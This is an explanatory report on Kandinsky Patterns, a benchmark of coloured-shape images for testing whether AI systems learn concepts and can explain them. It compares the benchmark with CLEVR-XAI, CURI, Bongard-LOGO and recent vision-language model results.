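# Kandinsky Patterns: Andreas Holzinger's test of concept learning and explanation in AI

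## What a Kandinsky Pattern is

A Kandinsky Pattern is a set of simple images of coloured shapes that all obey one exact rule, such as "every object is red". Both a person and a program can check whether an image obeys the rule. Researchers use the images to test whether an AI system that sorts them correctly has found the rule, and whether it can explain the rule to a person. Müller and Holzinger introduced the idea in *Kandinsky Patterns* (2019), along with a public dataset and three challenges for other research groups.

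Heimo Müller leads a research group in information science and machine learning at the Medical University of Graz, in Austria. According to the university's *Diagnostik- und Forschungszentrum*, the group works mostly on data from pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue, and studies the explainability of algorithms with Andreas Holzinger. Holzinger earned a doctorate on a topic in cognitive science in 1998 and a habilitation, the Austrian licence to teach at a university, in computer science in 2003, according to TU Graz. He is now a professor at BOKU, Vienna's university of natural resources and life sciences. His staff page there, *Andreas Holzinger*, describes him as a pioneer of interactive machine learning, in which people take part in the learning process.

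Holzinger, Kieseberg and Müller write in *KANDINSKY Patterns*, a magazine article of January 2020, that the idea for the patterns came from watching pathologists at work. A pathologist examines the shapes, colours, similarities and groupings in tissue (some speak of "geometrical architectures") and then has to explain the diagnosis in writing. A deep-learning classifier may reach 92% accuracy on a medical task and still leave a doctor unable to retrace how it got there. They argue that in medicine the reason for a result often matters more than the result itself. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) had made the same demand for explanation in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, a few months before the patterns appeared. Another concern was that learning algorithms need many thousands of training examples, while a human expert often has only a few data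 points to go on, as Holzinger, Malle and colleagues (2017), including Müller, had pointed out in *Towards the Augmented Pathologist*.

Tissue slides are poorly suited to these tests because nobody can write down the full rule that separates a diseased slide from a healthy one. A researcher can only judge a machine's explanation of a slide by comparing it with an expert's. Coloured shapes are less realistic than tissue, but the rule for classifying them is known.

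The name honours the Russian painter Wassily Kandinsky (1866–1944), who taught at the Bauhaus school in Germany from 1922 to 1933. Kandinsky believed that certain colours belong with certain shapes: yellow with the triangle, red with the square, blue with the circle. He ran a survey on this at the Bauhaus in 1923. Later experiments gave inconsistent results, and Makin and Wuerger (2013), in *The IAT shows no evidence for Kandinsky's color-shape associations*, found no evidence for the pairings using the Implicit Association Test. In that test people sort shapes and colours with the same two buttons, and quicker answers when two things share a button count as a sign of a mental link. Müller and Holzinger cite this study and keep Kandinsky's name and visual vocabulary but not his theory, so a triangle in their images can be blue as well as yellow. Holzinger, Saranti and Mueller (2021), in *KANDINSKYPatterns*,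 also credit him with the view that elementary geometric parts make up all perception, though the definitions don't depend on whether it is right. They see proof of this view in the experiments of the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel on the visual system of the cat.

### Figure, statement and pattern

Müller and Holzinger use three definitions, starting with the *Kandinsky Figure*. This is a square image that contains between 1 and *n* geometric objects, each with a shape, a colour, a size and a position. Objects do not overlap or cross the border, and a person must be able to recognise each one and tell them apart. The 2019 paper leaves *n* open; two years later Holzinger and colleagues capped it at what a computer can handle or what a human observer can still distinguish. The illustrations and the Human-Centered AI Lab's data repository, *dat kandinsky patterns*, use exactly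 four objects per figure, with three possible shapes (circle, square, triangle) and three possible colours (red, blue, yellow), in any position and at any recognisable size.

The second definition covers statements about figures. A *statement* about a figure *k* is either a function *s*(*k*) that returns 0 or 1, or a sentence in ordinary language that is true or false of *k*. The function must be pure, meaning that its output depends only on the figure.

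With these two in hand the third is short. A *Kandinsky Pattern* is the set of all possible figures for which the statement is true:

*K* = { *k* : *s*(*k*) = 1 }

The statement that defines a pattern is its *ground truth*. Two statements are equivalent if and only if they are true of the same figures. If the only colours are red, blue and yellow, "every object is red" and "no object is blue or yellow" define the same pattern. If green is added, they define different patterns. A figure also belongs to many patterns at once. An image of four red circles fits "every object is red", "every object is a circle" and "there are four objects", so the image alone cannot show which of these somebody had in mind.

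The 2019 definition of a Kandinsky Pattern, restated in 2021, covers only the subset of possible figures for which a statement is true. *Toward human-level concept learning* (Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues, 2023), a survey of datasets for testing concept learning, also calls the subset for which the statement is false a Kandinsky Pattern. The difference matters little formally, because the false subset is the pattern of the negated statement. But saying that a figure "belongs to the pattern" only makes sense under the narrower definition.

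### Which concepts a pattern can test

Every Kandinsky Pattern is a problem in concept learning, because the learner sees some figures that belong to the pattern and some that do not, and has to work out the rule. Müller and Holzinger take the term "concept learning" from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook on machine learning, where it means inferring a function with a yes-or-no output from examples of its inputs and outputs. They trace the idea to the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who in 1956 described a search for attributes that separate the members of a category from everything else. They also cite Joshua Tenenbaum's 1999 argument that people generalise both by abstracting a rule and by judging similarity to known examples, and that both are special cases of Bayesian inference. A system tested on a Kandinsky Pattern could sort many figures correctly by their similarity to figures it had already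 seen, without having learned a rule.

A pattern's difficulty depends on the concepts in its ground truth, which Müller and Holzinger list in order of increasing complexity. The simplest are the attributes used to define a figure, which are shape, colour, size and position. The next are existence, number and proportion, as in "4 red triangles and more yellow objects than circles". Spatial concepts follow, and can be absolute (left, upper) or relative (below, touching). One of their examples puts red objects on the left, blue objects on the right and yellow objects below blue squares. Logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not" combine these concepts.

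Above these are concepts that depend on several objects together. Gestalt principles (*Gestalt* is German for "shape") are regularities in how people see separate elements as groups or wholes. Under the principle of proximity, things close together look like a group even when they are quite different. Under similarity, things that are alike look like a group. Under closure, people perceive an object as complete although parts of it are missing or hidden. The paper's example is a figure whose objects form a circular group. People see a circle when eight small squares are arranged in a ring, although none of the objects is a circle. A program that lists the objects one by one, however accurately, will miss the circle.

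The highest-level concepts are what Müller and Holzinger call domain concepts, and their one example is a group of objects that people perceive as a "flower". According to the 2021 paper, no other dataset yet had concepts of this kind. They are also the closest thing here to the pathologist's work, which consists largely of recognising arrangements that have names in pathology. But domain concepts are harder to define exactly. A few lines of code can count red triangles, whereas "flower" depends on who is looking, and Müller and Holzinger note that a sentence is always evaluated in a specific context. Whoever writes the program that generates a flower pattern has to decide in advance which arrangements count as flowers.

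### The two-pairs example

Müller and Holzinger illustrate the definitions with a moderately difficult ground truth. A figure qualifies if it has two pairs of same-shaped objects, one pair matching in colour and the other differing, with no object in both pairs. For example, a red triangle, a yellow triangle and two blue circles would qualify.

Suppose that someone sees a few members of this pattern and proposes a rule. One candidate, *h*1, stops at "two pairs of objects with the same shape". It is too general, because it also lets in figures where both pairs match in colour, or neither does. Another, *h*2, is "two triangles of different colour and two circles of the same colour". Every figure that fits *h*2 does belong to the pattern, but the rule shuts out all the members built from squares, and those in which the triangles match and the circles differ. The figures that expose a wrong rule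 *h* are the ones on which it disagrees with the ground truth:

(*K*<sub>h</sub> \ *K*<sub>gt</sub>) ∪ (*K*<sub>gt</sub> \ *K*<sub>h</sub>)

The first bracket holds the figures that *h* wrongly admits, and the second holds those it wrongly leaves out. Müller and Holzinger call all of these the counterfactual figures for *h*. They use the term inconsistently. In the passage on concept learning they call every non-example a counterfactual, and the magazine article uses the word for "what if" questions. The first definition, based on where *h* is wrong, is the most useful, as a count shows.

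The counts below are this report's own, since Müller and Holzinger give none for these sets. If size and position are ignored, each of four distinguishable objects can have one of three shapes and one of three colours. That gives 9 possible appearances per object and 9⁴ = 6,561 assignments in total. Rule *h*1 requires either four objects of one shape (3 ways) or two of one shape and two of another (18 ways). Each of these 21 arrangements allows 3⁴ = 81 colourings, so 1,701 assignments satisfy the rule.

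The ground truth holds for 828 assignments. Of these, 648 come from the 18 arrangements with two objects of one shape and two of another. The shapes fix the pairs, one of which must match in colour (3 ways) while the other must not (6 ways). Either pair can be the matching one, so each arrangement has 36 valid colourings. The other 180 assignments come from arrangements in which all four objects have the same shape and can be paired in any way. A suitable pairing exists if three objects share a colour and the fourth differs, or if two share a colour and the others have the remaining two colours. That gives 60 colourings for each of the three shapes. The English statement of the ground truth is unclear about whether both pairs may have the same shape; if they may not, the total is 648. Rule *h*2 holds for 108 assignments.

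So *h*1 wrongly accepts 873 assignments and misses none, while *h*2 wrongly accepts none and misses 720. The table compares the accuracy of both rules on three kinds of test with that of a baseline that answers "no" to every figure. The first test draws figures at random. The other two are half members and half non-members. In one, the non-members are drawn at random, and in the other they all come from the 873 that *h*1 wrongly accepts.

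| Rule | Wrongly admits | Misses | Random figures | Balanced, random non-members | Balanced, non-members all from the 873 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 828 | 87.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| *h*1 (too general) | 873 | 0 | 86.7% | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| *h*2 (too narrow) | 0 | 720 | 89.0% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on random figures is not a useful measure. Only about one assignment in eight belongs to the pattern, so a rule that rejects every figure scores higher than *h*1, which has half of the rule right. *h*2 scores higher than both, though it misses 87% of the members. When the test has equal numbers of members and non-members, *h*1 reaches 92.4%, which would pass for success in many applications, even though it ignores colour. It scores this high because 4,860 of the 5,733 assignments outside the pattern do not have two pairs of matching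 shapes, so *h*1 can reject them on shape alone. Its accuracy drops to 50% only when every non-member in the balanced test is a figure that it wrongly accepts.

Counterfactual figures matter for this reason, but they are limited because each is counterfactual only relative to a particular rule. The 873 figures that show *h*1 is wrong can't show that *h*2 is wrong, because *h*2 correctly rejects all of them. The test's designer therefore has to guess which wrong rules a learner is likely to learn, and a system may well have learned one that nobody thought of.

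### The three challenges

For each published challenge, Müller and Holzinger supply figures that belong to the pattern, figures that do not, and figures that satisfy a simpler rule close to the ground truth but not the ground truth itself. In the second and third challenges, they call this last group "almost true".

In the first challenge, Objects and Shapes, small objects together form big circles, squares or triangles. A big shape may not contain small objects of its own kind, so a big square consists only of circles and triangles. Big squares have blue and red objects, big triangles yellow and red, and big circles yellow and blue. The rule combines a Gestalt concept with simple conditions on shape and colour. It is published, so the task does not include discovering it. Müller and Holzinger ask which algorithms can classify the figures, and which layers and regions of a neural network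 correspond to "small", "big" and the restrictions. In 2021 Holzinger and colleagues reworded the second question to ask about feature embeddings, the numerical representations that a network forms internally. They noted that a layer is a piece of architecture and need not correspond to any concept, and that the features for different concepts may be entangled.

The second challenge, Nine Circles, uses nine circles in a regular grid, and the third, Blue and Yellow Circles, uses circles of equal size in those two colours. Müller and Holzinger do not state the ground truth of either challenge in words. A solver gets only the sample images and must both train a network that classifies the figures and explain the pattern in natural language. The 2021 paper describes the third challenge as probably the hardest. It compares the challenge to Bongard-LOGO, a set of puzzles in which the solver must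 find what distinguishes two groups of drawings, because in both the viewer must see many small objects as one form.

The same paper presents the "almost true" figures as very important and new. Judging by the count above, they are important. They are new at most compared with earlier datasets, since the paper's own survey describes CURI, a 2020 dataset whose makers also chose non-examples that partly overlap with the concept. The "almost true" figures also cover only half of the counterfactual set, the figures that a rule wrongly admits. There is no separate group for members that a narrow rule would miss. This gap is smaller than it looks, because ordinary members reveal the error in a rule like *h*2 seven times out of eight, whereas ordinary non-members reveal the error in *h*1 less than one time in six.

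Müller and Holzinger caution that solving a challenge takes more than correct classification. The main aim, they write, is "explaining the successful classification by human understandable statements", rather than evaluating learning algorithms. A network that sorted every nine-circle figure correctly, including the "almost true" ones, would still leave its classifications unexplained.

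## What counts as an explanation, and how people explain the images

Whether an explanation succeeds depends on both the system that produces it and the person who has to follow it. Holzinger calls a system's ability to explain its output *explainability*, and a person's ability to understand that explanation *causability*. He modelled "causability" on "usability", the designers' term for how well a product serves its users.

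Holzinger and colleagues give longer definitions in their 2019 paper on medicine. Explainability, in their technical sense, means highlighting the parts of an algorithm and its internal representations that contributed to its accuracy in training or to one particular prediction. This definition doesn't refer to how a person thinks about the problem. Causability is how far an explanation brings a human expert to a given level of causal understanding, judged by its effectiveness, efficiency and the expert's satisfaction in a particular setting. They call causability a property of a person, but by this definition it also depends on the explanation and the context. For example, a pathologist may easily understand a sentence about cell shapes but learn nothing from a heatmap, which marks the pixels that most affected the system's output.

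Holzinger wants the two matched because an explanation that nobody understands is of no use to a doctor. In an ideal world, according to the 2019 paper, human and machine statements would be identical and would both agree with the ground truth. This is difficult because ground truth is often hard to define, especially in medical diagnosis, and because people look for causes, whereas most successful learning algorithms rely on probabilities and correlations. Müller and Holzinger compare the matching to finding the same areas on two completely different maps. A heatmap shows which pixels would have to change for the system to see an image as more or less like the predicted class, but the doctor still has to work out which concept those pixels stand for.

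Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, calls a good mapping necessary but not sufficient for understanding, which also depends on what the person already knows and expects. He wants interfaces to keep checking whether the user has understood, as a speaker does by watching a listener's face. He also wants them to use short sentences, since doctors have explained things to each other in language for centuries.

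Kandinsky Patterns remove the difficulty with ground truth, because whoever designs a pattern writes its rule. They help much less with explaining causes, because a figure belongs to the pattern "every object is red" by definition, and there is no mechanism behind the rule to discover. Holzinger, Kieseberg and Müller recommended the patterns for research on causality in their magazine article, but in 2021 Holzinger and colleagues conceded that the patterns did not yet test whether a network discovers causal principles. They thought work with counterfactuals might change this.

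### Finding the rule and translating the classifier

Müller and Holzinger set two problems. Problem 1 is to explain a Kandinsky Pattern when the ground truth is unknown and only a limited number of figures have labels. Problem 2 is to produce a sentence that is easy to understand and equivalent to the classification algorithm.

Solving Problem 1 means forming a hypothesis, testing it on figures and refining it. Examples alone can never settle the answer. With three shapes and three colours, there are 6,561 ways to assign a shape and a colour to each of four objects. Each assignment could lie inside or outside the pattern, so there are 2<sup>6561</sup> conceivable patterns, even ignoring size and position. Every new labelled example halves the number that remain, so after 1,000 different examples there are still 2<sup>5561</sup>. To arrive at one rule, a learner must favour some rules over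 others, such as those that can be stated briefly in terms of shapes, colours and numbers. If a network is biased towards different rules than a person is, the two can arrive at different rules that both fit the same examples.

Problem 2 is to translate a working classifier into an equivalent sentence, meaning one that is true of exactly the figures the classifier accepts. A researcher can test this equivalence by turning the proposed sentence into a short program, running it beside the classifier, and looking for a figure on which they disagree. One such figure refutes the sentence, so no panel of experts has to judge whether the explanation sounds right.

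Explanations of medical classifiers are rarely checked this strictly. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (2023) warns that explanations made after the fact are simplified approximations of a model, and that ambiguous ones can reinforce what the reader already believed. Someone could even misuse them to win trust by attributing a decision to an acceptable but irrelevant feature. The equivalence test can expose such a false attribution whenever the acceptable feature and the one the model actually used sort some figures differently.

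Refuting equivalence is much easier than establishing it. A sentence that is wrong about one figure in a hundred will pass a test on 100 random figures about 37% of the time. Nobody can check every figure, since objects can vary continuously in size and position.

The two problems can also have different answers. Suppose the ground truth is "every object is red", but a network has learned to accept any four-object figure with at least three red objects. "Every object is red" then solves Problem 1, but the correct description of the network is "at least three objects are red". The answers are the same only when the classifier makes no mistakes. Müller and Holzinger write about explaining a *successful* classification, so they probably had that case in mind, but a doctor may need an explanation most when the classifier is wrong.

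### Same figures, different reasons

The main limit of the equivalence test is that it checks only whether two statements are true of the same figures. Suppose every figure has four objects, each red or blue. "The number of red objects is even" and "the number of blue objects is even" are then true of the same figures. One network might count the red objects and another the blue ones, and either statement would pass as an explanation of either network.

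A designer can sometimes separate such reasons by allowing more figures. With five objects, the two sentences always disagree, because one of the two counts must be odd. But the designer must already suspect that the reasons differ, and a network trained on four objects may do something unrelated when given five.

In the 2023 survey, Holzinger and colleagues describe systems that answered questions about images correctly without necessarily following the reasoning steps in the ground truth. They think researchers should decide in advance, with the help of explanation methods, how far to accept different steps, so as to rule out accidental correlations. Later research calls such a case a reasoning shortcut if the system's internal concepts are not the intended ones. Similarly, the 2019 medical paper points out that experts often cannot explain their own decisions, so an accurate written diagnosis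 may not record what led the pathologist to it.

The test also ignores how long or clumsy a statement is. In the case with three shapes and three colours, 81 of the 6,561 assignments fit "every object is red", and a sentence that listed all 81 would be equivalent to those four words. Müller and Holzinger exclude such a list by requiring an easily understandable sentence, but they give no measure of understandability. Causability ought to supply one, and Holzinger and co-authors later proposed a System Causability Scale. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) describes the scale as measuring how well an explanation conveys cause and effect to its users. According to this survey, a good score may not be enough for medical decisions, for example when a doctor wants to know how different treatments would change the model's output.

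Müller and Holzinger are inconsistent about what an explanation requires. They say they aim to explain, not to evaluate algorithms, yet they also write that for a learning algorithm "an explanation can be seen as the successful classification algorithm". Accordingly, two of their three challenges ask the solver to explain the pattern "in an algorithmic way", by which they mean training a network to classify the figures. Taken literally, this means that an opaque network with perfect accuracy has already explained the pattern, and the challenge becomes an evaluation of algorithms, contrary to their stated aim.

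This result follows from their definitions, because a statement can be any pure function that returns 0 or 1, and a trained network with fixed weights and a yes-or-no output is such a function. The claim about successful classification is reasonable if "explanation" there means only "definition", since the network defines a set of figures but somebody still has to put the definition into words. But the paper also describes the aim of explanation in machine learning as finding areas of activation inside a network that correspond to the concepts in the sentence describing the figures. Meeting this stricter demand could distinguish the network that counts red objects from the one that counts blue. The paper has an exact test for whether explanations sort the figures the same way, but none for whether activations match concepts or whether an explanation is easy to understand.

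### Scoring heatmaps against known objects

CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark for heatmaps, uses another kind of ground truth, based on the exact pixels of each object. These are known because the benchmark builds on CLEVR, a 2017 dataset in which a program places three-dimensional shapes in scenes and pairs the scenes with questions such as "How many small spheres are there?" In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) objected that researchers could not agree on the best heatmap method because they had judged heatmaps mostly by eye or by indirect tests. The benchmark has 10,000 images and 140,000 questions, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where Wojciech Samek works.

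Heatmaps are scored against masks, which mark some pixels as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. A good heatmap should put most of its relevance inside the mask. A question about a single object has two masks, one for that object and one for all objects in the scene. Questions that can involve several objects have four. For "What colour is the sphere left of the cube?", a narrow mask covers only the sphere, a wider one also covers the cube, and the widest covers every object. The researchers compared ten explanation methods, and their results sometimes contradicted earlier comparisons. Among the best was layer-wise relevance propagation, a method Samek had helped to develop, which traces a network's output back through its layers to the pixels.

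A mask records where the relevant objects are, but a Kandinsky ground truth also specifies what matters about them, which a sentence can express. All the objects are relevant under both "every object is red" and "every object is a circle", so a perfect heatmap could look the same for either rule. A figure that satisfies "no object is blue" has no blue pixels to highlight. When eight small squares form a ring, their arrangement matters, but highlighting all eight does not show whether the network detected the ring or only counted squares.

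But heatmaps can provide evidence that the equivalence test cannot. If a network's heatmaps repeatedly concentrated on the red objects in the odd-and-even example, that would be some reason to think it counted the red objects and not the blue ones. Using both kinds of test would work better than using either alone.

Heatmap scores also have a weakness, because they are reliable only if the network uses the objects it ought to use. If it reaches the right answer from some other cue, an accurate heatmap will highlight that cue and receive a low score. Samek argues that researchers who fully control the scene and the question know exactly what the model has to look at. Such control makes other cues rarer but does not exclude them, since some systems skipped the expected reasoning steps on CLEVR itself.

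CLEVR-X, another extension of CLEVR, is closer to what Müller and Holzinger want because its explanations are sentences. As Holzinger and colleagues describe it, a program traces which objects a question depends on and fills a template with the properties the question asks about. When systems generated their own explanations on this dataset, their explanations were worst for counting questions.

### How 271 people explained the images

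To match machine explanations with human ones, researchers also need to know how people explain such images. Holzinger, Kickmeier-Rust and Müller (2019), in *KANDINSKY Patterns as IQ-Test for Machine Learning*, reported preliminary results from an online study with 271 participants. Most explanations relied on properties of individual objects (shape, colour and size) and on the number of objects. Comparisons such as "more" or "bigger" were significantly less likely, and location played almost no role.

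This only partly fits the order of complexity in the first Kandinsky paper. Müller and Holzinger had put position among the simplest concepts, along with shape, colour and size, but people hardly mentioned it. Number and comparisons of quantity were together on the next level, and people favoured number.

People may have rarely mentioned location because they pay little attention to position when they describe a few shapes, or because position did not help explain those particular images. The pattern "every object is red", for example, can be fully explained without mentioning location. To tell which reason applies, a study would need some patterns in which position decides membership and others in which it does not. The result also does not carry over easily from people explaining coloured shapes online to pathology, the model for the whole project, where experts do describe how things are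 arranged.

The results modestly support the claim that a machine explanation describing single objects and how many there are would use the kinds of words people choose for themselves. They don't show that people would struggle with other kinds of explanation. Almost anyone can understand "the red objects are on the left", including people who would never have put it that way. Causability concerns how well people understand a machine's explanation, and counts of what people say unprompted are at best indirect evidence of that. The counts also don't show whether an explanation is correct, since a very common one can still pick out the wrong figures.

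The IQ test for machines proposed in the title also needs more than these results. The three authors admit that intelligence has no clear definition. They want to find out whether algorithms can learn to think abstractly as people do or only pick up statistical correlations. An IQ score compares a person's performance on tasks of known difficulty with that of a reference population. How often people gave each kind of explanation doesn't show how difficult each pattern is or what a typical person would score.

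The authors planned next to compare the participants' explanations with those of machines, but their later accounts of the patterns contain no such comparison. The magazine article of January 2020 presents the patterns as a place to test both human and machine explanations, without results from either. In 2021 Holzinger and colleagues still planned to measure how well people describe the patterns and tell them apart, and to compare this with the performance of AI systems, though they did not assume that people would do better. The 2023 survey cites the online study when it recommends the patterns for comparing how people and machines refine a hypothesis, but it reports no results from such a comparison.

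## The argument that AI recognises patterns without learning concepts

Even without such a comparison, Holzinger and colleagues justified Kandinsky Patterns by arguing in 2021 that machines do well at standard recognition tasks but still lag far behind people at learning concepts. They repeated the argument, often in the same words, in the 2023 survey, which reviews other groups' datasets and methods, reports no new experiment and gives Kandinsky Patterns only a short passage.

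The authors do not number the steps of their argument, but it comes to this:

1. People learn new concepts from a few examples, even when the examples leave several rules possible.
2. People combine concepts they already have into new ones.
3. People learn by interacting with their surroundings, so they influence what they learn from.
4. Statistical learning systems depend on data that people have selected, sort things into a fixed set of classes, and often fail on new combinations of familiar features.
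5. A system can therefore score highly on a recognition task without having learned the concept, and researchers need controlled tests to find out whether it has.

### What supports each premise

The claims about people rest on earlier psychological research. Holzinger and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, on the logical building blocks of human concepts, for their claims about learning under uncertainty. They cite Lawrence Barsalou's 1983 work on categories that people make up on the spot, such as things to rescue from a burning flat. Holzinger's online study of 271 people doesn't support these claims, because it recorded how people explained the images, not how quickly they learned a rule.

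The passage on combining concepts closely follows the introduction to *CURI* (2020), in which Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues present a concept-learning test they built at Facebook. The two papers' agreement is therefore not independent confirmation. Both contrast people with "standard machine classifiers" that have a fixed set of classes, and conclude that people reason in "unbounded" concept spaces.

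For the premise about interaction, Holzinger and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Misra and co-authors, an odd source because it describes a machine that learns by asking its own questions about images. The machine was rewarded for questions likely to improve its accuracy. According to the 2023 survey, it needed fewer examples than usual and did about as well on CLEVR, the dataset of three-dimensional shapes, as systems designed for CLEVR. So machines could learn through interaction, although passive training was common.

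The premise about machines has experimental support. Systems of the time did poorly on CLEVR even when a test image differed from a training image in one attribute. In experiments with text, Keysers and co-authors kept the basic elements the same in training and test but made their combinations as different as possible, and accuracy fell as low as 20% in some cases. But the survey also describes a neuro-symbolic system that learned an entirely new colour and handled unseen combinations of attributes, so its evidence doesn't show that learning machines must fail at recombination.

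The survey's background section goes further and describes AI as "more specialized and focused on specific tasks or domains". This is no longer true, since general-purpose models now prove open mathematical conjectures and solve visual puzzles they weren't built for. The survey also states that AI has only the abilities that people programmed or trained into it, but this does little to distinguish AI from people, whose abilities also come from what they were born with and what they have learned.

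The conclusion holds without that claim, and without any of the premises about people. The rule for the two-pairs pattern, which ignored colour and still reached 92.4%, is enough to establish it. The comparison with people matters for a different claim, that machines are *worse* than people at learning concepts.

### The human comparison in Bongard-LOGO

The main direct evidence that AI recognises patterns without learning concepts comes from another test. In the late 1960s the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard drew a hundred puzzles, each with six images that obey a rule and six that break it. The solver has to state the rule. A hundred puzzles are too few to train a modern network, so Nie, Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 new ones for *Bongard-LOGO* (2020). They used LOGO, a programming language whose commands steer a "turtle" that draws lines.

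In 3,600 of these problems the concept is an arbitrary sequence of strokes. Another 4,000 use recognisable shapes or pairs of shapes, and the remaining 4,400 use abstract attributes such as "convex" or "symmetric". Whether a feature matters depends on the problem. A zigzag line counts as different from a straight one in a stroke problem, but a trapezoid drawn in zigzags is still a trapezoid in a shape problem. The solver has to sort new images by whether they fit the rule, without having to state it, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

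Nie and colleagues trained eight systems on 9,300 problems and tested 12 people on 20 problems from each test set. They gave people a single score covering both kinds of abstract problem.

| Test set | What is new in it | Best system | "Expert" people | "Amateur" people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form shapes | One more stroke than in training | 66.3% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| Basic shapes | New pairs of shapes | 73.3% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
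| Abstract shapes | New pairs of attributes | 63.9% | 90.7% | 71.0% |
| Abstract shapes | An attribute absent from training | 65.4% | 90.7% | 71.0% |

The "experts" were the half of the participants who followed the instructions carefully, rather than specialists, and the "amateurs" were the half who skimmed or ignored them. The experts beat every system by a wide margin. On abstract shapes, however, the amateurs led the best systems by only six or seven points, less than the reported spread of 9.6 points in the amateurs' scores. With six people in each group, the study is good evidence that attentive people outperformed the systems of 2020, but weak evidence about people in general.

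One system scored 78.7% in training but only 50% to 54% on the test sets, so almost nothing it learned in training helped it with new problems. This is the kind of failure Holzinger and colleagues have in mind. But a low score doesn't show why a system failed. It may have misperceived the strokes, or seen them correctly and inferred the wrong rule.

The 2021 paper describes this human study at the end of its passage on Bongard-LOGO. The 2023 survey puts the same paragraph after a discussion of Keysers's work, where a reader could easily take it for a result about all the datasets. In 2021, Holzinger and colleagues had not yet measured human performance on their own patterns. They listed this as future work, along with test splits to check generalisation and a grammar of the concepts relevant to medical diagnosis. The 2023 survey reports none of the three.

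### Eight criteria for a test

The most useful part of the survey is a list of eight things that the designer of a concept-learning test should decide. The table turns each into a question and applies it to Kandinsky Patterns.

| Criterion | Question for the designer | Kandinsky Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Concept distribution | How often does each concept occur? | The designer can set this |
| Generalisation | How do test images differ from training images? | No dedicated splits in the 2021 or 2023 paper |
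| Complexity | How many objects, relations and steps are there? | Adjustable, from one colour to Gestalt groupings |
| Bias | Which accidental regularities could a system exploit? | Depends on the choice of non-members |
| Ground truth conformity | Does the system get its answers in the intended way? | The rule is exact, but it prescribes no steps |
| Ambiguity | Can one image fit several concepts? | Yes, every figure belongs to many patterns |
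| Causality | Does the test ask what would happen if something changed? | No |
| Domain transfer | Does the skill carry over to a real field? | Medicine is the goal, but the survey reports no test |

The criteria can conflict. Early designers tried to remove every bias, but Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that an algorithm can tell image collections apart by their peculiarities, however carefully people gather them. Later designers accepted some bias because real data have it too. A test with equal numbers of every concept makes guessing harder, but it is less like clinical data, in which some diseases are rare. Holzinger and colleagues do not rank the criteria or say how to trade one for another. They do give a common measure of generalisation, the drop in accuracy when the data change.

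### What each test can show

CLEVR is best at locating errors in reasoning. In *CLEVR* (2016), Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues objected that systems could answer earlier question sets without reasoning by exploiting their biases, and that those sets mixed several sources of error. Each CLEVR question therefore comes with a small program that lists the reasoning steps. In an example from *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, the steps are to select the red objects, find what is to the left of them, and count. A second version, CoGenT, pairs colours and shapes differently in training and test. But CLEVR gives the system the question, so it doesn't test whether the system would have found the rule unaided.

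In CURI, the system has to find the rule from five scenes that fit a concept and 20 that do not, then sort new scenes. Vedantam and colleagues deliberately chose examples that fit more than one possible concept. They drew on 14,929 concepts and divided them so that, for instance, a system is never trained on "exactly three squares" but has to learn it in the test.

They also measured how much each division demands, using two ideal learners. Both weigh every rule they know by how well it fits the examples. The strong learner knows the training and test concepts, and the weak one knows only the training concepts. For a performance measure *M*, such as accuracy, the *compositionality gap* is

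*M*(strong) − *M*(weak)

If the gap is near zero, a system could do well on the new concepts by treating them as old ones, and a good score would be weak evidence that it can combine concepts. Neither Bongard-LOGO nor Kandinsky Patterns has a comparable measure. Without one, a researcher who withholds some combinations from training can't tell how much the test depends on those combinations.

Holzinger and colleagues consider Bongard-LOGO the closest relative of their challenges. It offers human scores and an effectively unlimited supply of shapes without names, but it does not test explanation. Kandinsky Patterns allow an exact check on stated explanations, but neither the 2021 nor the 2023 paper includes human scores. The two would complement each other well, since Bongard-LOGO measures whether a learner can apply a concept and Kandinsky Patterns measure whether it can state it.

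### The premises against newer evidence

Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in text. They have no fixed list of classes, which makes that part of the premise about machines out of date. They can also attempt Bongard's original puzzles from the twelve images alone. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024) found that the best of eight models, OpenAI's o1, solved 43 of the 100 puzzles. It solved 57 when it could choose from a list of all 100 solutions, and 91 when the list had ten. The models also made mistakes when the researchers told them the two concepts and asked only which one each image showed, so some of their difficulty was in perceiving the images.

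*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, by Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), reports the newest result on the original puzzles. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 of 99 puzzles alone and 51 as part of a larger system. The 20 people in the study by Wüst and colleagues averaged about 47, and the five best averaged about 63. In the larger system, the model proposes rules and writes short programs to test them on the images. An optimisation procedure sets any numerical threshold, such as how stretched a shape must be to count as "elongated". When no program works, the model judges the images directly.

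These scores put machines level with the average person on puzzles that Bongard designed to expose machines' weakness. The comparison is uneven, though, because the larger system received the correct rules of other puzzles as examples, whereas people had one puzzle in their instructions. The systems may also have memorised the solutions, which have long been online. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the two sides of each puzzle, and accuracy barely changed (83.5% before and 83.8% after). But the model already had the rule and only had to apply it, so the result is weak evidence of whether it remembered solutions when it had to find them.

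The failures still fit the premise about combination. The system missed "triangle on the concave side of an arc", although the models recognised triangles and concave shapes in other puzzles about as well as people did. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues found a similar weakness with photographs in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025). One model proposed the rule "contains candle or candles", although the members combined candles with a birthday cake and a non-member had candles too. One small model's average accuracy across five datasets rose from 57.4% to 70.9% when a separate program searched its descriptions of the images for a logical rule.

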